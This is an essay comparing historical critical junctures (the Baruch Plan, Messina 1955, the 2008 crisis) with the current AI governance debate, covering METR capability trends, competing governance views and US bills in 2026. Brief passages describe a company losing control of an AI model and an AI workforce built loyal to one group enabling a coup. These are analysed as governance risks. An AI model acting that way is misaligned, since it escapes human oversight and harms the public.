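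But the evidence about Stalin also weakens the case that September was a real chance for agreement. An article published by the IAEA, the UN's atomic agency, calls the failure a "tragedy of mutual distrust", and the Franck Report had predicted that only distrust could prevent an agreement. If distrust was the cause, a friendly early approach might have helped. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before Stimson had written his memorandum. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

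Neither fact is conclusive. A government may build a weapon partly to have something to trade, and Gromyko's memory may have been somewhat biased by hindsight. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, but this was after a Soviet adviser warned that seeming to oppose all inspection made the country look bad, which suggests he was thinking mainly of appearances. International ownership of the world's uranium was probably never close. A smaller agreement, such as a pause in production, is harder to rule out because nobody seriously tried to negotiate one.

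*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that the early nuclear years temporarily widened what was politically possible. This was certainly true of what an American official could propose. A plan to hand the country's most powerful weapon to an international body would have sounded absurd in 1940, but a version of it was government policy in 1946. The men who wrote it could easily take their success in Washington as a sign that the world was open to the plan, but adopting it also required Stalin's agreement. They recognized the stakes and the time limit but probably overestimated how open the moment was, which would make their hopes a false alarm.

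Others saw the same opportunity but wanted to use it differently. James Forrestal, the US secretary of defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any rival could attack with such weapons were "our years of opportunity". Several generals and newspaper columnists favoured a preventive war, and so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to someone who heard him speak.

In the same months, Americans settled a smaller institutional question, whether the army or civilians would control the country's nuclear programme. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to civilians. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that American scientists spent far more effort on this question than on examining their government's plans for international control. That may have hurt the cause of international control, but Congress and the president could decide the domestic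 question by themselves. Civilians still run the laboratories and factories that make American warheads.

### Messina and the empty British chair, 1955

In June 1955 the foreign ministers of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg met at Messina in Sicily. Their countries, known as the Six, already had a common market for coal and steel, and the ministers agreed to study further integration. A committee under Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, started work in Brussels in July. *The Intergovernmental Committee established by the Messina Conference*, published by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, describes how the committee met from Tuesday to Friday every week and worked on the assumption that there would be a general common market.

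The Six invited Britain, which sent Russell Bretherton, a trade ministry official. In October the British government decided to leave the talks because it thought success very unlikely and not very desirable. Bretherton went home in November. CVCE's *The position adopted by the United Kingdom* traces the decision to fears that a common market would lead to a federation, disturb trade with the Commonwealth and limit Britain's freedom to negotiate with the United States.

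The forecast looks worse now than it did then. In August 1954 the French parliament had blocked a plan for a European army that all six governments had signed, and there was no obvious reason to expect it to prefer a customs union. A more pro-European French government, under Guy Mollet, took office only in early 1956, after Bretherton had left. CVCE notes that the report Spaak's committee finished that spring did not yet bind any government.

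Some supporters of European unity also misjudged what would matter. Jean Monnet, who had designed the coal and steel pool, expected more from a joint atomic energy agency than from a common market. Both began in 1958, the agency as Euratom and the market as the European Economic Community. Few people now remember Euratom, while the Economic Community grew into the European Union.

Britain's larger mistake was to withdraw from talks it expected to fail. In August 1955 Bretherton had written to London that Britain could guide the talks in almost any direction, but would then share responsibility for the result. Even if London gave the talks only a one-in-five chance of success, it had a reason to stay and shape them, since British exporters would have to live with any agreement. But staying would also have made an agreement more likely, and London did not want one. Ministers' dislike of the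 project also gave them an obvious motive to believe it would fail.

The choice remained open for a time. Britain proposed a looser free trade area that would include the Six, and in June 1957, according to *Britain, France and the Integration of Western Europe, 1957-1961*, the French premier hinted at support. Charles de Gaulle ended those talks in November 1958. Britain applied to join the Community in 1961, but de Gaulle vetoed its entry in 1963 and blocked a second attempt in 1967.

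When Britain finally joined in 1973, it had to accept a farm policy and a budget system that the Six had designed for themselves. The Six had also agreed the outline of a common fisheries policy on 30 June 1970, the day entry talks opened. British governments spent years after entry trying to reduce the country's budget contributions.

Capannoli's *Nessuna occasione mancata* rejects the usual story of a missed opportunity and argues that Britain's decisions must be understood in the circumstances of the time. The Commonwealth bought far more British goods than the Six did, and few voters wanted closer union with Europe. The argument is a fairly good defence of staying out, but a weaker defence of Britain's forecast. A government can have good reasons not to join something and still be wrong about whether it will exist, as Britain was.

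### The financial crisis of 2008

Hardly anyone underestimated the importance of September 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on the 15th, and within weeks the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, were calling for a new Bretton Woods, after the 1944 conference that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a system of exchange rates tied to the dollar. In March 2009 the head of China's central bank, Zhou Xiaochuan, proposed gradually replacing the dollar in countries' reserves with a currency managed by the IMF. In April, after the G20 summit of large economies in London, Brown announced that a new world order was emerging.

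In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), the Canadian political economist Eric Helleiner found very little of this new order. The US Federal Reserve did more to contain the panic, by lending dollars to other central banks, than the G20 summits did. The dollar remained the dominant international currency. New international rules still left markets a great deal of freedom, and the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up to coordinate regulators, had almost no power over its members.

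By contrast, Daniel Tarullo, who had led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation, judged in 2019 that the post-crisis rules had made the largest banks much more resilient. But he thought regulators had done too little about risks outside banks.

The new rules for bank capital are an example of what he had in mind. A bank's common equity is its shareholders' money, which takes the first losses. Before the crisis, international standards let a bank hold as little as 2 in common equity for every 100 of assets, weighted by risk. Under Basel III, agreed in 2010, the minimum is 4.5, with a further buffer of 2.5 that a bank can use only if it limits its dividends and bonuses. A loss of 3 would wipe out the equity of a bank that held only the old minimum, but would leave 4 in a bank that held the new minimum and the buffer. The largest banks must hold even more. American regulators also began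 testing every year whether big banks could survive a severe recession, and in 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest banks in the eurozone.

Helleiner and Tarullo mostly judge different institutions, so both can be right. The 2008 crisis was probably a critical juncture for the rules on large banks but not for the world's monetary system. The two do overlap on regulation, where Helleiner can reply that Basel III is a stricter version of an existing approach, from a committee that has existed since 1974. The change was large for a bank's shareholders, but outside the eurozone it did little to alter who makes the rules.

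The two institutions differed in who could change them. Zhou could not replace the dollar just by proposing to. The United States has enough votes in the IMF to block major changes, and investors had reacted to the panic by buying dollars. China held nearly two trillion dollars in foreign reserves, much of it in American bonds, so it would have lost heavily if the dollar had collapsed. Bank regulators, on the other hand, could write new standards through their existing committee in Basel, and the banks that might have fought those standards had just needed rescuing.

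Comparing 2008 with Bretton Woods also made the task look quicker than it was. British and American officials had been drafting plans for about two years before the 1944 conference, while the leaders who met in 2008 had no comparable draft. The Bretton Woods plan called for freely convertible currencies, but most European currencies did not become so until the end of 1958. Helleiner made a similar point in a 2010 article and expected any new system to take shape slowly.

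One lasting change began before Lehman failed, looked like a technical matter, and attracted far less attention than the summits did. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend dollars to the European and Swiss central banks through swap lines. A year later it had about $580 billion in such loans outstanding to central banks around the world. Six central banks made the arrangement permanent in 2013 and used it again in March 2020 to calm markets. The changes to bank regulation, which people did notice, have been less secure. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized American banks, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

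### Recognitions that improved in the telling

Two of the most quoted remarks about recognizing history were shaped considerably by later retelling. On 20 September 1792, a French revolutionary army held off the Prussians at Valmy. The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who was with the Prussian army, describes telling the discouraged soldiers that evening that a new epoch of world history had begun and that they could say they had been there. He published this account in 1822, thirty years later, when the effects of the French Republic and Napoleon on Europe were well known.

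Goethe probably sensed in 1792 that something large was happening. A week after the battle, he wrote to his friend Karl Ludwig von Knebel that he was glad to have seen it all with his own eyes, and that when people came to speak of this important epoch, he would be able to say he had played a very small part. The speech to the soldiers is much more precise, but the only evidence for it is his own later account.

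When President Nixon visited China in 1972, somebody asked the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, about the French Revolution, and he said it was too early to say. According to Nixon's interpreter, Chas Freeman, Zhou was talking about the French upheaval of 1968, Campbell reports in *Too early to say* (2011). The remark nevertheless became a stock example of how far ahead Chinese leaders think, as Marginal Revolution's *It is too soon to tell* (2011) recounts. Neatorama's *Too Soon to Tell* (2011) quotes Freeman's explanation that the misunderstanding was "too delicious to invite correction".

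Freeman's version also depends on memory, since he was recalling a conversation from thirty-nine years earlier. But it is more plausible than the legend because students in 1968 had used the language of revolution and of the Paris Commune. If Freeman is right, Zhou was declining to judge an event less than four years after it happened, which is about as much time as had passed when Bellin called Tunisia a success.

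## Whether rapid AI progress has opened a window for institutional choice

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are about four years of evidence on whether AI has started a critical juncture. Few people now doubt that AI is a shock, but people disagree about whether it has made institutions open to choice and, if so, which institutions and for how long.

### How fast AI is improving

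METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

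The exact figures are uncertain. A news article on the same update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), gives about a working week instead of 27 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would take to do them. In January 2026 she forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later a new model scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too low. November's figure is close to her January forecast, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

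Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent gains may therefore be more impressive than they look on METR's chart.

AI is also speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on METR's study of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October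 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

### Why fast progress is not enough

A chart of AI capabilities doesn't show whether anyone's choices can decide what happens to an institution. Imagine two worlds with identical METR charts. In the first, a treaty is possible because the American and Chinese governments would each accept limits on AI if the other did, and both could enforce them at home. In the second, no treaty is possible because every company and government expects its rivals to go ahead regardless and feels it has to do the same.

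Rapid progress can even leave less room for institutional choice. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, they would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and legislators would be voting on rules for systems very different from those that existed when they started. Some large changes may also happen without any identifiable decision. If thousands of firms each replace a few clerks with software because it is cheaper, the pressure on unemployment insurance builds steadily until the system has to change. Capoccia and Kelemen would call that a tipping point rather than a critical juncture.

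### A window that is open and closing

Sucha (2025) argues in *Before AGI arrives* that democracies have a window from 2025 to 2030 to establish effective governance of AI, because AGI may arrive after that. AI advances exponentially while democratic institutions move at their usual speed, and private companies already control 85 to 90 per cent of the field's computing power and talent. He fears that democracies will lose power permanently if governments miss this window. He wants €5 billion of public investment a year, new forms of governance and international coordination.

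His date for the window's closing depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and experts disagree widely about that. The figure for companies' control is a good reason to hurry, but it also weakens his case a little, because if companies already hold nearly all the computing power and talent, governments may have less choice than he suggests.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, makes a similar case that doesn't depend on AGI. It wrote ten scenarios of AI's future and looked for what they had in common. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* concludes that even today's systems could transform labour markets and shift political power, so a slowdown in research would not give governments much more time. It also describes several ways the window could close. One is that technology companies have threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions as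 a bargaining tactic, and the threat gets stronger as hospitals and banks come to depend on AI.

CFG's most worrying mechanism concerns coups. Coup plotters like those Singh studied in Ghana depend on many people who might refuse to go along. CFG points out that developers could build an AI workforce to be loyal to a single person or group. A ruler with such a workforce would need far fewer people's consent, and citizens would lose one of the main ways they have reversed bad institutional choices. This is speculative, but it would end the opportunity for institutional choice more firmly than any law could.

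CFG is less confident about acting quickly than its title suggests. It warns that the AI Act may be premature and could lock European institutions into a path that doesn't suit the way AI develops. It therefore recommends hiring more technical experts, making policy easier to revise, and producing quantitative forecasts. These measures would be useful whether or not a juncture is under way.

Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, apply the idea of a critical juncture to AI directly. They begin with Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Black Death. The plague made labour scarce across Europe. Lords in the east were able to hold wages down and serfdom grew stronger, while in the west workers gained power and feudalism weakened. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to magnify existing differences between countries in the same way, for four reasons:

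- AI affects many sectors differently, and each country will favour the sectors it depends on.
- Law changes slowly, so old laws will shape the response. A 2024 study found that an American platform removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as violations of privacy. China had adopted specific rules on deepfakes in 2022.
- Access is very unequal. The United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are not online at all.
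- Governments disagree about what AI is. Britain built an institute to test models for serious dangers, while the United Arab Emirates appointed an AI minister and spent heavily on chips.

They expect more divergence if capabilities grow fast and stay concentrated in a few countries, and less if capabilities grow slowly and spread. This prediction is useful because people can check it. It also matches one of Boas's early tests, which is whether a change is happening differently in different countries.

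Yet countries could diverge without anyone having had much choice. In the story of the plague, the lords' existing power largely decides the outcome, as Capoccia observed of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory in general. In the deepfake example, too, no American legislator chose to protect copyright better than privacy. Nagar and Eaves write that AI "will certainly present another critical juncture", which is reasonable if a juncture is a major shock that makes countries diverge, but much too confident under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition. The Emirates appointed their AI minister in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so that decision cannot have been a response to the recent acceleration.

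American policy is better evidence of openness. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. If one election can reverse a country's policy, choices still matter there and nothing is locked in yet. But Biden's order put few binding limits on companies, so revoking it changed less in practice than the two presidents' language suggested.

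### Shut until a crisis opens it

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Other countries mostly want access to the technology and investment, and worry that strict rules would make them lose both.

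Regulators also have far less money than the companies they oversee. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. Governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous AI is, which makes it hard even to begin negotiating.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before one happens. But a crisis can briefly weaken vetoes and concentrate authority, and those who have prepared will shape what follows.

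Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises, including the 2008 financial crisis. That crisis hit all the major economies at once, officials broadly understood its cause, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues regard the resulting rules as a success, although Helleiner found much less change at the international level.

The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel appointments and operations. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. Britain then centralized its response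 to cyberattacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but it produced few new rules because no international body had the authority or a plan.

COVID-19 was far larger, with more than 7 million recorded deaths and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths in total. It still led to few lasting international arrangements. Governments argued about where the virus came from, treated experts as partisans and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) could not make them cooperate. The Pandemic Agreement that its members later adopted leaves important commitments vague or non-binding.

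From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues derive the conditions for lasting reform. The problem should be undeniable, the harm should fall on all major powers alike, experts in the affected field should already have authority, and a suitable institution should already exist. Three cases are too few to establish four conditions, particularly when the conditions come from the same cases. They are plausible, though, and we can apply them to crises that the paper mentions. The entries below are rough judgments:

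| Crisis | Similar harm to major powers? | Clear cause? | Existing body that could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failures freeze financial markets | Probably | Perhaps | Central banks and the Financial Stability Board |
| A small group releases a pathogen designed with AI | Perhaps | Probably disputed | WHO, with weak powers |
| Autonomous weapons attack the wrong target | No | Probably disputed | None with real power |
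| A company loses control of a model | Depends on where it happens | The company holds most of the evidence | AI safety institutes, which mostly advise |

Only the financial crisis looks much like 2008, and it would probably lead to better rules for banks. A crisis serious enough to justify a treaty on the most dangerous AI systems might look more like COVID-19, with governments blaming one another. If so, even a crisis that serious might not open a window for institutional choice.

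The main practical advice is to draft treaties before a crisis. Governments would settle a treaty's purpose and core obligations, write it in separable parts so they could adopt those that fit the crisis, and rely on existing bodies to enforce it. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays, until they needed the treaty. The contrast between Bretton Woods and the 2008 summits gives this advice some support.

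Wilkinson and colleagues use the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full draft had been ready for years. The example supports drafting early, but it does not fit their larger argument well, because no sudden disaster preceded the agreement. Governments came to agree through years of formal and informal talks. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep the continent free of military bases, did not follow a disaster there either. Both agreements asked countries to give up less than a strict AI treaty would, so Wilkinson and colleagues may still be right about AI. But a government that took their argument to mean that talks before a crisis are pointless could miss an opportunity like Kigali.

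CFG also thinks serious international cooperation may have to wait for a grave incident, although it believes the window for institutional choice is closing now. These positions are compatible if the window is for domestic rules and only treaties have to wait.

### Many slow changes instead of one juncture

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, reject the idea of a single decisive period. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call both technologies normal, even though both transformed society, because people adapted to them over decades and remained in control.

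Their argument depends on separating four stages, which Narayanan sets out in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: the invention of new methods, product development, early adoption, and the deeper adaptation that follows. METR's chart is about the first stage. Factory electrification shows how long the last can take. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had put a motor on each machine and rearranged the building and the work around it.

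If AI follows this pattern, institutions will have time to adjust and correct mistakes. Drastic measures adopted in the belief that everything depends on the next few years could then do more harm than good.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are also sceptical of a single transforming moment. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they trace the idea to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's writing about a coming "Singularity". That origin may explain why the idea appeals to people in the industry, but it does not show that the idea is false. Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible.

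The evidence since 2025 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on some points. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that needs judgment, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's.

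These gaps may not last. Newsroom America also reports that the newest models have reached "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The doubling of the research pace at Anthropic is a bigger problem for the normal-technology view, because it concerns an exception that Narayanan allows. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct unless a discontinuity occurred, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and the process speeds up. Faster research doesn't make hospitals or courts adopt the results any faster. A doubled pace is not yet a discontinuity either, but it is what one would expect to see first if one were coming.

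Narayanan and Kapoor would warn against reading too much into any one of these findings, even an impressive chart. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found this strange, since one product should not change anybody's view of where AI is heading.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on institutions, writing that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". They still expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and they want governments to put resilience at the centre of their response. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think these institutions need serious reform. They now agree with Sucha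 and CFG that large reforms are necessary, and disagree mainly about whether there is a deadline.

Slow adoption does not rule out a critical juncture, however. Electricity took half a century to spread, but American states settled who would regulate it in roughly a decade. New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electricity companies in 1907, and most other states followed while most American homes still had no electricity. The industry had a large part in the decision. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, had been calling for state regulation since 1898, partly to avoid public ownership. State commissions still regulate private electricity companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could be entirely right about how AI will spread while some lasting rules about who oversees it are being decided now.

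### The most influential time in history

Some people distrust all claims that the present is special. The philosopher William MacAskill gave the best-known argument for this distrust in a 2020 paper, "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, who thought we were living at it. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then instead of saving them for later. If humanity lasts a very long time, our century is one of a huge number, so he argues that, before looking at any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that ours is the most influential.

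Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, and each century is equally likely to be the most influential. Then the odds that ours is the most influential are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that AI progress like today's is certain to occur in the most influential century and would occur in only one in a hundred of the others. This evidence multiplies the odds by 100, to about 1 to 100, which is still a probability of only about 1 per cent. To reach even odds, such progress would have to be about 10,000 times more likely in the most influential century than in any other.

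MacAskill also argues that people's knowledge and ability to shape the future have grown over time, so an altruist in 1600 would have done better to save for later generations. If this trend continues, people after us will be more influential than we are.

Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher, criticized both arguments in a reply and said that the definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways. Someone in first-century Judea could have affected two thousand years of religion with very little money, but had no way of knowing how. Whether that was an influential time depends on whether we count what people could have done or only what they could reasonably have expected to do.

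Toby Ord, another philosopher, objected to treating every century alike. If humanity can destroy itself or fix its institutions permanently, the century in which that happens will probably be the most influential, and it is more likely to come early than late, since the event can happen only once. Under Laplace's rule, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening on the next. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the starting probability for this century would be about 1 in 3,000, however long the future might be.

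If we treat ourselves as a random draw from all the people who will ever live, we should also be surprised to be born very early. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if 100 trillion will be born in total, we are among the first 0.1 per cent. Someone who reasons this way consistently should suspect that the future is shorter than that, and a shorter future makes it less improbable that ours is the most influential time.

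None of this matters very much for critical junctures, because to call something a critical juncture is a far weaker claim. It doesn't rank the present against every other time, and there have been thousands of junctures, often several in one country within a century. Suppose, for illustration, that one important institution in twenty is at a juncture in any given year:

| Claim | Before the evidence | If the evidence is 20 times likelier when the claim is true | If it is 100 times likelier |
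|---|---|---|---|
| This is the most influential of 10,000 centuries | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| The same claim, starting from Laplace's rule | 0.03% | 0.7% | 3% |
| A named institution is at a critical juncture | 5% | 51% | 84% |

Evidence that would barely change the probability of the first claim is enough to make the last one more likely than not. MacAskill accepts in the same paper that the present may be unusually influential, partly because humanity still lives on one planet and the economy cannot keep growing at its current rate for thousands of years. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people should start preparing now.

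A milder suspicion is still justified, because advocates of reform announce closing windows in quiet times too. If they do so in 90 per cent of real junctures and 30 per cent of other cases, an announcement raises the probability of a real juncture only from 5 to about 14 per cent. METR's chart shouldn't raise it much further, because the advocates are already reacting to the same progress. If China let foreign inspectors examine how its companies train their models, that would be much stronger evidence about the chances of a treaty than another doubling of the time horizon.

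## Signs that a window for choosing AI institutions is open or closing

In July 2026 Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman, warned that the window to get AI policy right "is closing". Congressman Jay Obernolte's press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes Peters in support of a bill. In October Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the window felt wide open. Partnership on AI had already written in *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* that the year's decisions would "set trajectories for years to come".

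Any of them may be right, but campaigners talk like this in most years. Six other signs are harder to create just by talking, because they depend on what people expect, which options they have and what they stand to lose. Most of the evidence is American, so the institution here is whatever decides whether a company may build or release the most powerful AI models in the United States. A sign may mean something quite different for another institution, such as a treaty.

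### Dispersed expectations about who will govern AI

A survey could look for the dispersed beliefs that Callen and colleagues expect at a critical juncture more directly than their newspaper index, which is not specific to AI. It could ask:

> On 1 December 2031, who will have the final say over whether a company may release its most powerful new AI model in the United States? Please divide 100 points among these answers, giving more points to the likelier ones.
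>
> - The company itself
> - A federal regulator, under a law passed by Congress
> - The president or his officials, without such a law
> - State governments
> - An international body
> - Somebody else, or nobody

Interviewers would then ask the question twice more, first supposing that Congress passes a law on advanced AI in 2027, and then supposing that it passes none before 2031. They would ask the public and, separately, company executives, congressional staff and officials. Having respondents assign points to the answers instead of choosing one would show how unsure each person is as well as where people disagree.

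The survey would be evidence that a window is open if people spread their points over several answers, more widely than a year or two earlier, and moved many of them depending on what Congress did. It would be evidence against a window if nearly everyone gave 90 points to the same answer, or if people spread their points widely but didn't move them whatever Congress did, since they would then think that something other than Congress decides the outcome.

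Someone who has never thought about AI law may give every answer about 17 points, and their ignorance could be mistaken for a sign that the window is fully open. A control question would help, such as who will decide in 2031 whether a new airliner may carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration has certified American airliners for more than sixty years, so anyone who spreads their points evenly on that question too is probably guessing.

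The nearest existing survey comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which asked more than 350 experts to look ahead to 2035. They rated how coherent they expected the governance of AI to be on a scale from 0 to 100. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 80 per cent expected low coherence. Three-quarters expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 per cent thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful of these.

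This is evidence against a window for a world treaty, because the experts mostly agree that governments will not coordinate. It is much weaker evidence about American regulation, since global governance could be incoherent whether the United States had a strict regulator or none at all. The slider also records only a best guess, so an expert who chose 20 may have been sure of it or may have had no idea.

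The CFR questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, lists possible events, such as a binding treaty or the nationalization of a leading AI company, and asks experts how far each would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. This is close to a conditional forecast and is worth copying. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, ran a workshop in which professional forecasters and specialists worked from four possible states of the world in 2030. According to Metaculus, the workshop aimed to find the policies that would most influence which of the four comes about.

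Polls of the public are more common, but most measure what people want rather than what they expect. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71 per cent trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61 per cent for technology companies and 51 per cent for federal agencies. But a person can trust experts and still expect the companies to decide. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* comes closer because it concerns what people think the government will do, though someone who doubts that policy will work may still be sure who will make it.

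### Rival designs and the people who could enact them

In late 2025, the main federal proposal on AI was to stop states from regulating it. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them, and asked officials to draft a national framework that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but Republicans in Congress wanted a statute that could. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported three weeks before the order that they were circulating new wording.

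A year later there are three detailed proposals in Congress for regulating advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
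| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| Form in early December | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

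SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that included developer liability, but the governor vetoed it, and the state bills that followed left liability out. SAFE AI would even let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

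The sponsors have also quickly changed their position on overriding state laws. In June, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding so many state laws made it worse than nothing. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

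Some people still want a single national law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces them. The president supported this side in December 2025. The terms have moved so far within six months, which is good evidence that they were negotiable.

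The White House has a different design. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late September Trump announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Renaming the technology changes very little, but a few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and the treasury secretary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) identifies its leader as the director of national intelligence.

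The White House's approach differs more from the bills than the bills differ from one another. A regulator in the Commerce Department would have legal powers and duties that outlast a president. A group of senior officials under the intelligence director can act within days, but the next president can dissolve it just as fast.

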